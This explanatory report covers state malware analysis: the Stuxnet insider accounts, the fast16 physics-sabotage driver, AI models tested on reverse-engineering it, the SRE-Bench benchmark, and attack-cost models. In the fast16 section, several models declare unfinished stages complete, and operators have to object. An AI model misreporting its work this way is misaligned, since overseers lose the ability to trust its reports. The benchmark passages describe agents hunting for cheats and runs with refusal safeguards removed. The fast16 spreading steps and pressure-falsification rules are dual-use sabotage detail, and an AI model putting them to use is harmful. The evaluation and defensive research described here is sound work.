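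In January 2024 Modderkolk gave a different account in the Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant*. In this version, the insider was a Dutch engineer who worked in Dubai, may have brought in the malware with a water pump, and died in a motorcycle accident in early 2009. Langner doubted that a pump could carry Stuxnet. The two accounts differ on the man's identity and method, and both rely largely on anonymous sources, so only the existence of an insider seems reasonably certain.

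The code is consistent with the use of an insider. Stuxnet 0.5, which existed by November 2007, could spread only through Step 7 projects, so the attackers needed a way to get it close to the right engineers. An insider's death in early 2009 would also support Langner's idea that the attackers began adding zero-days in June 2009 because they had lost direct access. But the code would look the same if an unsuspecting contractor had carried it in. If Zetter and Modderkolk are right, the attackers also spent about three years getting somebody into the plant, which the code doesn't show.

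### A scorecard by kind of claim

The scorecard below rests on about half a dozen cases. Nearly all the leaked secrets come from the United States and its allies, so they are much less useful for checking claims about Russian and Chinese tools. Analysts also publish the conclusions they feel sure of, which should make their record look better than it would if they had to answer every question about a sample.

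| Kind of claim | Hits | Misses and omissions | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function: what the tool does | Hard-drive module matches IRATEMONK; Regin plugin matches QWERTY | No clear miss in these cases | Strong |
| Authorship: who made it | Equation tools came mostly from the NSA; Regin was a state platform | The "group" was several teams in two agencies; CrySyS Lab misread SIG37; Regin's reporters named no state | Good on common origin, weaker on organisations |
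| Delivery: how it reached the target | Symantec suggested a contractor or insider for Stuxnet | Outsiders did not find the Dutch-recruited insider | Partial |
| Purpose: why it was built | Stuxnet was meant to damage centrifuges at Natanz | The wish to prevent an Israeli air strike left no trace in the code | Good on the technical aim, poor on the politics |
| Completeness: how much of the arsenal is known | Kaspersky warned that it saw only a small part | Outsiders missed the firewall tools and EternalBlue; only 12 of 45 NSA signatures have a named match | Poor |

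## fast16: a 2005 sabotage tool decoded in 2026, first by people and then by AI

The name fast16 became public in 2017, in a leaked NSA list of drivers, but nobody outside a government explained what the driver did until April 2026. By July, AI models had worked on the same files, supervised by the people who had first explained them. Few other pieces of state malware allow such a close comparison between human and AI analysis.

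### A worm that stayed on one network

SentinelLABS found the file svcmgmt.exe in the old collections. It is a carrier, a program that installs and spreads other programs. Its compiled part is fairly generic, and an encrypted Lua script controls most of its behavior. SentinelLABS thinks this let the makers adapt the script and the payload to each target while leaving the carrier largely unchanged.

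The carrier has room for several spreading modules, which its makers called "wormlets", but this copy contains only one. It spreads in four steps:

1. The carrier copies itself into the Windows system folder, gives the copy the same creation date as a genuine Windows file, and registers it as a service.
2. It lists the other computers it can reach and skips any with an address outside the local network.
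3. It copies itself to the remaining ones through a shared folder and starts a service on each.
4. It sleeps for a set time and then searches again.

The worm uses Windows' own administration features rather than exploits. According to SentinelLABS, it relies on weak or default passwords. Symantec found that it also acts with the rights of the logged-on user.

A scientist who doubts a result can repeat the calculation on a second computer. If the worm has reached that computer too, both give the same wrong answer. SentinelLABS thinks this is why the makers wanted the tool to spread. The address check kept it away from everyone else, including most of the people who might have sent a copy to an antivirus company.

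### 101 rules for changing a program

The payload is the driver, fast16.sys. It loads when Windows starts and intercepts programs as Windows reads them from disk. It changes only the copy in memory, so the program file stays intact.

The driver waits until the Windows desktop has opened, then looks for program files with the word "Intel" at a particular place in the header. Intel's compiler often left the word there, so the driver's makers probably knew which compiler had produced the software they were targeting.

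In those files the driver looks for 101 short byte patterns, each with a rule attached. Some rules make it save an address for later use, and others make it replace an instruction with a jump to the attackers' code. A pattern can include wildcards, which match any byte, so that one rule fits several versions of the same code. Some rules apply only after another has matched. SentinelLABS compares this to the way advanced antivirus products scan for malware.

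Most of the inserted code only redirects the program. One much longer block does arithmetic with decimal fractions and rescales the numbers in three lists. SentinelLABS could tell from this block that fast16 falsifies calculations, but not what they were about.

### Finding the software behind the rules

The rules were also the best clue to the target, because each pattern is a fragment of the program it was written for. SentinelLABS converted the patterns into signatures for YARA, a standard tool for searching files, and ran them on a large collection of software from the period. Fewer than ten files matched two or more patterns. The strongest matches were three engineering programs: LS-DYNA 970, which simulates crashes and explosions; PKPM, which analyses building structures; and MOHID, which models the movement of water.

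Short patterns can match by accident, because compilers produce the same few bytes in many unrelated programs. Symantec's analysts went through the rules and confirmed LS-DYNA as a target. They added AUTODYN, another program for simulating explosions, which SentinelLABS did not yet have in the right version. They did not confirm PKPM or MOHID, though they said some patterns might belong to other simulation programs.

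Symantec also found that the rules fall into nine or ten groups, each for a different build of LS-DYNA or AUTODYN. The attackers must have learned which builds their target used, probably over several years. They seem to have added one group for an older build after a group for a newer one. Symantec suggests that the users noticed strange results and went back to the old version, and that the attackers followed. It calls this evidence anecdotal, and the attackers may have found out late that somebody in the organisation had never upgraded.

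### What happens above 30 grams per cubic centimetre

Symantec describes three ways fast16 falsifies results. The one for LS-DYNA acts only if the simulation uses one of three mathematical models of high explosives, and only after a certain value has grown to five times its starting value. Neither a simulated car crash nor a small trial run would meet these conditions, so a user who tested the software on a simple problem would have got correct results.

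Once the density of the simulated material passes 30 grams per cubic centimetre, fast16 reduces the pressure that the program calculates. The reduction follows a straight line, from 100% of the true value at a density of 30 to 1% at 60:

share of the true pressure = 100% − 99% × (density − 30) ÷ 30

At a density of 33, the reduction is 99% × 3 ÷ 30, or 9.9%, so about 90% of the true pressure remains. Symantec tested this and found that the simulated material compressed more than it should have, as expected of a material that pushes back less. The density of 60 only sets the slope of the line, so the simulation never has to reach it.

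The method for AUTODYN works in much the same way but has four settings for different versions of the software. In the steepest setting, the pressure falls to 73% at a density of 33 and to 10% at 40. The remaining method Symantec describes is cruder. If its input is between 30 and 65, it immediately cuts the output to 10% and keeps it there, except the first and sixteenth times the program reaches that point, when it does nothing.

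Ruben Santamarta had analysed the same arithmetic a few days after SentinelLABS published, without knowing what the numbers measured. Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine* describes a function of 1,104 bytes with a 170-byte block of settings. One part monitors the simulation until it has progressed far enough, and another alters the numbers. Low values pass through unchanged, middle values fall along a straight line, and high values come out as a fixed fraction. The boundaries between these ranges stay fixed once the attack begins, so the false results no longer follow the physics of the simulation.

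Santamarta read the numbers 60, 48 and 19 in the settings but could not tell what unit they were in. He guessed that the attackers wanted engineers to think some material was stronger than it was, and doubted that anyone would ever identify the process. In Symantec's reading, 60 and 48 are densities at which the pressure reaches its lowest setting, and 19 is about the normal density of uranium in grams per cubic centimetre. Tungsten and gold have nearly the same density, so the 19 alone would not show that the metal was uranium. But there are few reasons to simulate high explosives compressing such a dense metal to more than one and a half times its normal density, and the obvious one is a nuclear weapon.

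As with Stuxnet, it took nuclear expertise to interpret the numbers, and Symantec thanks the Institute for Science and International Security for its help.

### No known victim

Nobody has publicly identified a computer that fast16 infected or a simulation that it falsified. SentinelLABS points to reports that link LS-DYNA to Iranian research relevant to nuclear weapons. This fits the payload, but the link is circumstantial because engineers in many countries use LS-DYNA for ordinary work. The driver can't run on Windows 7 or later, so this version would have become useless once the target upgraded its computers.

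The effect on the users is just as uncertain. Symantec's test suggests that the material would have looked easier to compress than it was, which could make a bad design look good. Symantec also considers the opposite result possible, or results so odd that they only wasted the users' time. An expert might have noticed that the falsified pressure did not fit other values in the same simulation. Symantec concludes that fast16 would probably have delayed a weapon in any of these cases. That is plausible, but it depends on how the users reacted, which researchers cannot learn from a sample of the malware.

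Some version labels in the files follow a convention from the Unix systems of the 1970s and 1980s, which is rare in Windows code from 2005. SentinelLABS takes this as a sign that the makers were experienced engineers from a government or military environment. The labels are weak evidence of who employed them, because programmers keep their habits when they change jobs.

### Five models that saw a rootkit

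Vitaly Kamluk presented fast16 at Black Hat Asia and described how five AI models had failed to analyse it by themselves: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek Reasoner and Grok 4.2 Reasoning. At best, they concluded that fast16 was a rootkit, malware that hides deep in the operating system. SentinelLABS gives this account in its July 2026 study *Frontier Models Tackle Autonomous Long-Horizon Malware Analysis*, which Red Sky Alliance's *Beyond Vulnerability Discovery* reprints. The mistake is understandable, because rootkits also intercept file reads, and according to SentinelLABS most human analysts first drew the same conclusion.

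The models were much more useful as assistants. The original analysis took Kamluk three weeks of dedicated work. With help from Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, a less experienced reverse engineer could do the job in 8 to 10 hours, which is 12 to 15 times faster, assuming a 40-hour week. This probably overstates the models' benefit, because SentinelLABS had already solved the sample and could recognise mistakes.

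### An investigation in eight stages

SentinelLABS then turned its own investigation into a test. Each model got the sample, the disassembler IDA Pro, a written version of the team's method, and a workspace with no internet connection. It had to produce an annotated database of the code, with sensible variable names, correct data types and all the hidden components extracted. It could explain how the malware worked only after submitting a finished database for approval, and it had to tie every claim to an address in the code, so it couldn't pass by writing a plausible essay.

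| Stage | New material | What the model had to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The carrier and report templates | Annotate the carrier and the components inside it, decode the Lua script, recognise the patching engine and report its findings |
| 2 | One LS-DYNA installer | Work out whether and how the rules would affect it |
| 3 | Other versions of LS-DYNA | Pick out the real targets, since most versions are not |
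| 4 | PKPM and MOHID | Recognise that they are unsuitable as targets |
| 5 | Parts of AUTODYN | Test Symantec's claim about a version that SentinelLABS did not yet have |
| 6 | Public reports on fast16 | Compare each outside claim with its own evidence |
| 7 | Examples of good threat reports | Write a report fit for publication |
| 8 | More AUTODYN files | Reconsider its conclusions without overreacting |

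SentinelLABS judged each model on local analytical quality, meaning whether it made sensible technical decisions with the evidence it had, and on investigative horizon, meaning how long it kept this up as the material grew. The team deliberately did not combine the two into one score. Keeping them separate gives a fuller picture of each model, but the results depend on the testers' judgment, and another laboratory could not easily reproduce them.

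### The one model that finished

GPT-5.5 sometimes worked for a day or two without interruption but never got past the first stage. Much of its work was careful, and it repeatedly rejected changes that would have improved a count but made the decompiled code less accurate. However, it left enough small defects that it never put together a complete package for review. Neither a higher effort setting nor using several agents reliably helped.

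SentinelLABS ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, only once, with a budget of $100. The model lost 113 functions from its database and had to restore them from a backup. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 got further than GPT-5.5. However, they tended to declare a stage finished while it still had visible defects, and the operators had to object.

GPT-5.6 Sol completed all eight stages in all three of its runs, each at a different effort setting. SentinelLABS reports no other model finishing. Sol also declared work complete before later checks found serious problems, but it then fixed its procedure as well as the error. For example, it began recording a hash of each file, even for routine operations, so that it would notice if it had used the wrong version. It also found and corrected other conclusions that depended on the mistake.

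In one run, Sol found that some of the 101 rules matched MOHID and PKPM as well as LS-DYNA, and suggested that fast16 might be a general compatibility tool rather than sabotage. The matches were real, and SentinelLABS had seen similar ones early in its own work. Sol then checked whether the matches added up to a meaningful series of changes. They did in LS-DYNA, but in the other two programs they produced scattered fragments, often in generic code from the compiler. Sol withdrew the idea, kept the measurements, and marked the theory as rejected so that later work would not rely on it. SentinelLABS says Sol found better grounds for dismissing the two programs than its own analysts had.

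### What the operators did for the models

The word "autonomous" in the study's title needs some qualification. SentinelLABS reports that people set the goal, decided when to release evidence, pointed out important blind spots and judged whether the work was good enough, and it calls their part "consequential throughout". It also warns that it ran each model only a few times. Three successes in three runs is a good result, but a model that succeeds only half the time has a one-in-eight chance of achieving it.

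The operators also removed some of the hardest steps by giving the models the fast16 sample at the start and an LS-DYNA installer at the second stage. SentinelLABS had to find the malware in old collections and then search a large body of software for its target. Explaining how the rules affect a given program is still difficult, but much easier than finding the program.

GPT-5.6 Sol may also have been trained on the answer, since SentinelLABS published its analysis in April and Sol became available in the summer. The closed workspace stopped Sol from looking up the report, but not from drawing on it if it was in the training data. Even a vague association between fast16 and sabotage would have been enough to avoid the mistake that stopped the earlier models. The theory about a compatibility tool suggests that Sol wasn't simply repeating the published account, and no public report contained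 all the annotations that the first stage required. Pure recall is therefore very unlikely, but the training data may still have helped.

### Programs that no model has read

One solution is to write new programs for the test and keep them secret. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues, 2026) describes SRE-Bench, a benchmark built from 19 programs that experts spent more than 5,000 hours writing from scratch. The programs average about 16,900 lines of code and cover network protocols, games, file formats, malware and firmware. The team compiled them in different ways and protected some against analysis, which produced 262 compiled files. A model has six tasks for each file, and software checks the results. Some of the researchers work for OpenAI and Anthropic, which made most of the models in the study.

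The malware in SRE-Bench is a harmless imitation of six common types, including ransomware and a worm. The model has to write a tool that undoes everything the malware has done without damaging the user's own files. The model scores zero if its tool deletes everything.

The researchers don't release the programs, so anyone who wants to test a model has to ask them to run it. Their paper could end up in training data, so they included only details that a weak model can recover from the compiled files and replaced the names of important algorithms with those of similar ones. They also let AI agents look for ways to cheat. In an early version of a game, one agent found a hidden behaviour just by searching the file for readable text, because a programmer had left the behaviour's name in. The researchers removed the name and added a check for similar leaks.

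They tested whether these precautions matter by giving two models the same kind of task, involving a compressed file format, with three different programs. Each program came in eight unprotected builds.

| Program | GPT-5.6 Sol: builds fully solved | GPT-5.5: builds fully solved | Cost per build |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, about 1,100 lines | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | $0.90 to $1.60 |
| Public program with about 200 changed lines | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | $2.19 to $2.78 |
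| New, full size | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 | $24.37 to $31.45 |

The public program was large and realistic but almost as easy as the tiny one, because the models could recognise most of it. A tester who used a well-known sample such as Stuxnet would have the same problem, even after changing a few of its details.

### A test that one new model nearly solved

DAPLab's *SRE-Bench* gives results from August 2026, when researchers had tested five models. The best, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 61.4% of the tasks in an average file and fully solved 31.5% of the files. The researchers have since added newer models and repeated some tests with no spending limit and without the safeguards that make public models refuse hacking tasks.

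| Model | Average score, public version | Files fully solved, public version | Solved at first try, no safeguards | Solved within four tries, no safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.4% | 82.3% | 88.0% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | – | 82.1% | 98.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.4% | 31.5% | 55.8% | 68.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 43.0% | 26.9% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.8% | 12.5% | – | – |
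| GPT-5.5 | 17.0% | 3.8% | – | – |

The public scores leave out files on which a model refused to work or ran out of space. GPT-6 Astra produced a gradable result for only 181 of the 262 files. None of those 181 were games, a category in which GPT-5.6 Sol had not fully solved any files, according to Vals AI's *SRE Bench* (2026). Vals AI's leaderboard counts the missing files as failures, and by that count Astra fully solved 57%. The tests without safeguards covered all 262 files, so they give a better idea of what the model can do.

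Malware was the hardest category for most of the public models. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 2.06 out of 6, Claude Fable 5.1 0.19, and GPT-6 Astra 5.72. Part of the difficulty came from the instructions. When the researchers added one sentence explaining how they graded the cleanup, Claude Opus 5.5's rate of full solutions on the first try rose from 76.3% to 82.1% across the whole benchmark.

The protection techniques also affected some models much more than others. On otherwise identical builds, they reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's average score from 4.69 to 2.50 and Fable 5.1's from 5.33 to 0.32, while GPT-6 Astra's fell by only 0.10 points. One technique was a note asking AI systems not to analyse the program. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 immediately identified the note as having no effect, and in one case it helped a model find the protected code.

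GPT-5.5 did badly on SRE-Bench and failed the first stage of the fast16 test, while GPT-5.6 Sol did much better on both. But the two tests measure different things. SRE-Bench has far more samples and an answer key, but none of its tasks requires the model to recognise a number in the code as the density of uranium.

It also has a grader, which analysts of real malware lack. Without safeguards, GPT-6 Astra failed all four attempts on only two files, but on 69 others it gave both correct and incorrect answers. The grader could distinguish them, but nobody tested whether Astra could. The models in the fast16 test showed a version of the same weakness in judging their own work. They habitually declared unfinished work complete, so the operators had to grade it themselves.

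### People and models on the same job

*Humans vs. Machines* (2026) compares AI agents with people on two small reverse-engineering challenges. On both, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 beat the best human score or came within a point of it, while six other agents were much less consistent. Human analysts keep returning to code they have already read and refining their understanding, whereas the successful agents kept fetching new parts of the program. They still covered about as much of it as the people did.

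Success on small challenges is a poor guide to success on longer work, as the 1,100-line program in SRE-Bench shows. Claude Opus 4.8 matched the best people on these two challenges but did not finish the fast16 investigation.

Analysts already use the models. *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria et al., 2026) surveyed 153 practitioners about this as part of a study of how people and language models work together. Italy's digital agency, AGID (2026), reports that GPT-5.4, given instructions written for the task, reconstructed a complete chain of malware files by itself and identified the type of malware. The same model misidentified fast16 as a rootkit. AGID's malware was probably much closer to the model's training data than fast16 was, and the tailored instructions may also have helped. The agency still had doubts about relying on commercial models because of the cost and the need to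 send sensitive samples to an outside company.

*Use of LLMs for Malware Analysis* (2026), by a malware analyst at the German security company G DATA, warns about a different risk. The analyst has seen people post convincing AI-written reports full of mistakes and receive praise for them. Some researchers paste scrambled code into a chatbot and treat the result as fact, although they know it probably contains invented details. SentinelLABS's demand for an address behind every claim is a good defence, but it only works if somebody who understands the code checks the addresses.

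SentinelLABS does not expect the models to replace senior reverse engineers, but it thinks one expert supervising them can now produce more. If it's right, researchers could find much more in the old collections that contained fast16. Files stay there for years without anyone understanding them, partly because there are too few analysts.

### Reading an attack and carrying one out

Attackers also need reverse engineering to find flaws in software whose source code they don't have. But an analyst starts with finished malware, can run it as often as necessary, and loses little by guessing wrong. The makers of fast16 had to learn which simulation software their target used and keep up with its updates. They also had to get the worm onto the right network and falsify the physics calculations without making the results absurd. A mistake in any of these steps could have exposed the operation.

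Spence and colleagues left exploit writing out of SRE-Bench because it would have mixed two separate skills in one score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 88.0% on SRE-Bench and 42.4% on ExploitGym, a test of turning known flaws into working exploits. The tests differ in difficulty, so the gap between these scores doesn't measure how much better the model is at analysis. EconoTimes (2026) reported clearer evidence that a model can be better at one of these skills than the other, since GPT-5.6 Sol finished the fast16 investigation but failed every attempt at a simulated attack on a company network.

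## Estimating skill and effort from what is recovered

Kamluk took three weeks to explain fast16, but outsiders don't know how many people built it, how skilled they were or how long they worked. Analysts have to infer this from what the team produced.

### Counting zero-days, versions and programmers

The easiest way to estimate skill and effort is to count the parts of the malware that are hard to get. Stuxnet's four zero-days suggested a rich and skilled attacker, because experts usually need a long time to find a new Windows flaw. But its makers may not have found all four. *Hakin9* had already described the printing flaw, and the Equation Group's worm Fanny had used the shortcut flaw since 2008, so a partner could have supplied the shortcut flaw. The other two may reflect the makers' own research, unless they bought them.

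Prices can also mislead. RAND (2024), a report on protecting AI models from theft, gives the example of an analyst who estimates that a Chrome exploit costs $500,000 to buy or develop. A state that already has the exploit, and the staff and servers to use it, pays far less for one more attack.

Different versions of a piece of malware show how long a team kept working on it. Symantec estimated in 2010 that a core team of five to ten people developed Stuxnet in six months. It gave no calculation, so this was probably a judgment by people who knew how long such software takes to write. The company's oldest sample at the time was from June 2009, and it said it would not be surprised if the attackers had started earlier. Somebody had in fact already uploaded Stuxnet 0.5 in November 2007, and the makers added an exploit in March 2010, so the work lasted at least 28 months. Six months may still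 be about right for the later versions alone.

Analysts can also estimate a minimum number of programmers from differences in style. If one module checks carefully for errors and another ignores them, or if two modules solve the same problem in different ways, different people probably wrote them. Stuxnet's Windows code and PLC code require such different skills that the team almost certainly included several specialists. But programmers often reuse other people's code, which makes a team look bigger than it was. Shared rules have the opposite effect. The Equation Group's tools looked like the work of one group partly because the NSA had told its developers to use the same encryption library.

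### What the attackers must have known

A tool's fit with its target can reveal work done before anyone wrote the code. The best example is Stuxnet's valve attack, which Langner considers about ten times as complex as the speed attack. It had to deal with the exhaust valves that Iran had added to each stage of its cascades. Langner thinks Iran designed this valve system itself, probably between 2003 and 2006. Pakistan, which had the same type of centrifuge, apparently had fewer breakages and may not have needed such a system. The Siemens controllers that ran Iran's system only went on sale in 1999, and there is no evidence Iran worked closely with Khan's network after 1994.

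If Langner is right, the attackers needed recent information from Iran to know about the valves, which they could not have learned about from old Pakistani designs. They had this information by November 2007. The sample is therefore good evidence of a successful intelligence operation and gives a rough date for it, but it doesn't show how many people took part or how many earlier attempts failed.

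The evidence for a test plant is weaker. Symantec found the code mostly free of bugs, which is unusual for malware and suggests careful testing. Sanger's sources described tests on centrifuges from Libya. But to test the valve attack properly, the attackers would also have needed a copy of Iran's valves, sensors and control software. They may have built one, or tested the parts separately and relied on calculations for the rest.

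### From one million dollars to one billion

Symantec's upper estimate, ten people for six months, comes to five person-years. At an assumed $200,000 per person per year, including overheads, the code would have cost $1 million. The Langner Group estimated that Stuxnet cost around $10 million to develop. In *Stuxnet*, Cluley doubts a claim that the malware cost a billion dollars. One of his readers guessed that the claim came from an interview with Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA.

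The range is this wide partly because people choose to include different things. The table is only an illustration, and all its numbers are assumptions except the figure for the coding team, the three years that journalists say it took to get an insider into Natanz, and the 164 centrifuges in a cascade.

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 10 people for six months | $1.0 million |
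| Insider | 20 people for three years | $12.0 million |
| Test plant | 164 centrifuges at $20,000 each, and 20 people for two years | $11.3 million |
| Total | | $24.3 million |

With these assumptions, the code accounts for about 4% of the total. Doubling the coding team would add only $1 million, but doubling the other two items would bring the total to almost $48 million. Outsiders know least about those two items. Flame is a partial exception, because Fillinger and Stevens could use its certificate to estimate how much computing a collision required, though not the salaries of the people who worked on it.

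In *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017), Rebecca Slayton of Cornell University compares Stuxnet's costs and benefits for both sides and concludes that it probably cost the United States and Israel far more than it cost Iran. The biggest expense was intelligence. Engineers pass on much of what they know about running a plant by word of mouth, so hackers cannot steal it from a computer, and getting it takes spies on the ground, who are expensive. Skilled labour dominated the costs on both sides. The attackers needed nuclear engineers as well as hackers, and Iran needed people to manage and defend its systems.

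Valeriano (2017), in *Offending and Defending in Cyberspace*, objects that Stuxnet is probably an outlier. It was an enormous operation against an isolated plant that was cheap to protect, so its cost ratio may not apply to other attacks. But Valeriano recommends that other researchers use Slayton's method of estimating both the attacker's and the defender's costs, and argues that the talent of the people involved needs more study.

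The benefits are as hard to measure as the costs. Slayton thinks Stuxnet delayed Iran's programme by less than three months. The Langner Group thought it had achieved about as much as an air strike, which an Israeli military official expected to delay the programme by two or three years. These estimates differ by a factor of at least eight. According to Slayton's *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, the perceived benefits were likely about a hundred times the costs for each side, so the people in charge probably didn't worry much about spending. If so, even an accurate budget would be a poor measure of the skill required, because the attackers had no strong reason to be efficient.

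### Why capable hackers use simple tools

Analysts often judge attackers by how advanced their code looks. In the Belfer Center paper *The Legend of Sophistication in Cyber Operations*, Ben Buchanan argues that people use the word "sophisticated" too freely. A company that has lost its customers' data looks less careless if its attackers were sophisticated, and its insurer may be more likely to pay the claim. Security firms also get more attention for reports about sophisticated attackers.

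In 2015 the British telecoms company TalkTalk called one breach of its systems "sophisticated and coordinated". At least one of its breaches that year reportedly used SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into a website's input. The method is old, and basic security measures can block it. Police arrested three teenagers and a 20-year-old.

Buchanan proposes a more careful assessment, based partly on a framework by David Aitel, who used to work as an NSA operator. It has six technical parts:

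- where the attackers get their tools
- how they use them
- how their malware communicates
- how thoroughly they test it
- how well it survives attempts to remove it
- how well they protect their other operations if one is exposed

Buchanan also judges skill by speed, mistakes and the ambition of the mission. A sample can reveal a lot about how malware communicates and survives, but speed and mistakes are mostly visible in the victim's logs, which outsiders seldom have. Speed is also a doubtful sign of skill in sabotage, where patience can be more useful.

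Researchers who carefully assess one operation may still underrate the people behind it. According to Buchanan, capable attackers have good reasons to use the least sophisticated tool that will work. Public tools are cheap, need little training and make attribution harder. If victims find them, the attackers lose nothing valuable. The Equation Group seems to have followed this principle with its hard-drive module, which researchers believe it used only five times. Attackers also have to choose where to direct their effort. In Buchanan's view, Stuxnet's makers devoted a lot of effort to testing and less to secrecy.

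Counting exploits can be a badly misleading way to estimate skill. Fast16 used none, so it would rank far below Stuxnet, yet it went unexplained for much longer, probably in part because its makers kept it on one network. A count of exploits would not reflect that design choice.

Jon Lindsay's *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013) considers the work of turning code into a weapon as well as the code itself. Lindsay thinks that because a working cyberweapon is so complex, hacking adds a little to the power of states that are already strong. He therefore rejects the theory that hacking lets weak states challenge strong ones. His argument fits Slayton's view that physical sabotage requires expensive knowledge of the target.

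Langner, by contrast, thinks attackers could manage an attack like Stuxnet without a state's resources, because its tactics would work against other targets. Schneier on Security's *More on Stuxnet* (2013) quotes his estimate that well over half of the development cost went into hiding the attack, most of it into the valve attack. An attacker who didn't mind being noticed could save that money.

Both sides may be right about different attacks. A group that wants to break something in any poorly protected factory can choose a target it already understands, but a state that wants to damage one particular plant for months without its engineers noticing has to learn how that plant works. A test that leaves out the need to hide is therefore much easier than the task Stuxnet's makers set themselves.

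The cost of one operation may not be well defined. The Hertie School's announcement of a later talk by Lindsay describes Stuxnet as one thread in two decades of secret campaigns. If several campaigns share an exploit, a test plant or a spy, the cost of each depends on how the shared expense is divided.

### RAND's five levels

RAND avoids estimating the cost of individual tools. Its scale of operational capacity (OC) sorts attacks by the resources and abilities available to the attackers:

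- **OC1:** amateurs
- **OC2:** professionals looking for easy opportunities
- **OC3:** criminal groups and malicious insiders
- **OC4:** routine operations by leading state agencies
- **OC5:** the few operations that the most capable states care about most

Each level includes all the abilities of the levels below it. The levels apply to operations, so the scale allows for Buchanan's point that a capable state may sometimes mount a modest attack.

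RAND defines an OC5 operation as one with up to the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for several years and a budget of up to $1 billion. These experts are years ahead of public knowledge, and they can use infrastructure their state has built over decades, intercept communications and count on legal protection. At the rate assumed above, 1,000 people would cost $600 million over three years, which is consistent with that budget.

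The public evidence for this level is mostly about the size of whole organisations. RAND cites a US defence budget for 2020 that included at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations. It also cites a report that American spy agencies carried out 231 such operations in 2011, and an FBI director's statement implying that China had more than 175,000 hackers. None of these figures shows that anybody has spent $1 billion on a single operation.

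The rest of the evidence comes from interviews with 32 experts, six of whom were government information-security specialists in national security. Many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew about had never become public. RAND concludes that anyone who studies only detected attacks will underestimate what the best attackers can do. The interviews are probably as close as a public report can get to classified evidence, but readers cannot check what the experts said.

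The experts also rated how feasible 38 ways of stealing an AI model would be for attackers at each level, from 1 (hardly feasible) to 5. Eight methods scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 but higher for OC4 or OC5. The ratings are for attacks on an average technology company with ordinary security, so they don't show how an OC5 team would do against a well-guarded target. The experts agreed much less about OC4 and OC5 than about the lower levels. Some of their widest disagreements were about attacks that few people have seen, such as those that use a large stock of zero-days.

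Others have since adopted the scale. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses it to plan the protection of AI companies' research secrets. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* sets out requirements for data centres that could plausibly withstand an OC5 attack. If RAND set OC5 too high or too low, both documents may have the same error.

### Turning attacker levels into numbers

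RAND's levels don't show how much damage AI could do. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) tries to estimate this with nine attack scenarios, each tied to one level.

| Level | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| OC1 | Phishing |
| OC2 | Data theft; breaking in to sell the access to others |
| OC3 | Overloading websites; ransomware against small firms; ransomware against large firms |
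| OC4 | Sabotage of a small infrastructure site; sabotage of a large one |
| OC5 | Espionage |

Each scenario combines four factors:

expected yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose ten groups each make five attempts a year, each attempt has a 2% chance of success, and each success causes $10 million of damage. The expected damage is $10 million a year. If AI lets each group make ten attempts a year and raises the chance of success to 3%, the expected damage rises to $30 million a year.

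In the model, an attacker has to succeed at every step it includes, such as getting in, moving through the network and taking data out. Small improvements at each step therefore combine into a larger one overall. An attack with ten independent steps and a 90% chance of success at each has a 35% chance overall. If AI raises the chance at each step to 95%, the overall chance becomes 60%.

Murray and colleagues first estimate the risk without useful AI from past attacks and expert reviews. They then ask how the factors would change if attackers had a model that could solve benchmark tasks of a certain difficulty. One benchmark, Cybench, has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. The other, BountyBench, has 40 real software flaws that companies had paid people to report. Finally, they draw thousands of random values from the experts'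 ranges to produce a range for the total damage.

For one scenario, nine cybersecurity experts made estimates, discussed them and then made new ones. Murray and colleagues also used language models as experts, which let them cover all nine scenarios. The human experts disagreed more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their estimates of AI's effect varied more for harder benchmark tasks. The language models' estimates were often more cautious about quantities and less uncertain than the human experts' estimates. They aren't necessarily more accurate, since models with similar training may make the same mistakes.

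The AI of 2025 increased the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios. There was no consistent pattern of AI helping weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse. The estimated risk was much higher still for a model that could reliably solve every task in both benchmarks. AI has improved so much since 2025 that that estimate is probably closer to the current situation. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

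The models are weakest at the top of the scale. For OC4 and OC5, Murray and colleagues describe the steps only in general terms, because outsiders often don't know the methods. They have no OC5 sabotage scenario, so nothing in the set closely matches Stuxnet. They also have to infer how much help a state agency would get from AI's results on competition puzzles and software flaws, neither of which tests whether AI can recruit an insider. Their method still improves on a single judgment that an attacker is "sophisticated", because a critic can see which number to dispute.

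### Stuxnet, part by part

The same approach works for Stuxnet if each part of the operation gets two scores, one for what the attackers achieved and one for the effort it took.

| Part | What the attackers achieved | Effort behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Code | **Observed:** samples of Stuxnet 0.5 and three later versions | **Inferred:** Symantec's five to ten people for six months, for the later versions |
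| Exploits | **Observed:** four zero-days and two stolen certificates | **Unknown:** the makers may have found, bought or borrowed them |
| Plant knowledge | **Observed:** the code contains the sizes of all 15 stages and the format of the device labels | **Inferred:** Slayton considers intelligence the great expense |
| Test rig | **Inferred:** the code has few bugs, and officials described tests on Libyan centrifuges | **Unknown:** nobody has published its size, staff or cost |
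| Delivery | **Inferred:** infection records lead to Iranian suppliers, and journalists describe an insider | **Unknown:** accounts of the insider conflict, and failed attempts would leave no trace in the code |
| Stealth | **Observed:** the false library and the replayed sensor readings | **Inferred:** Langner's estimate of well over half the development cost |

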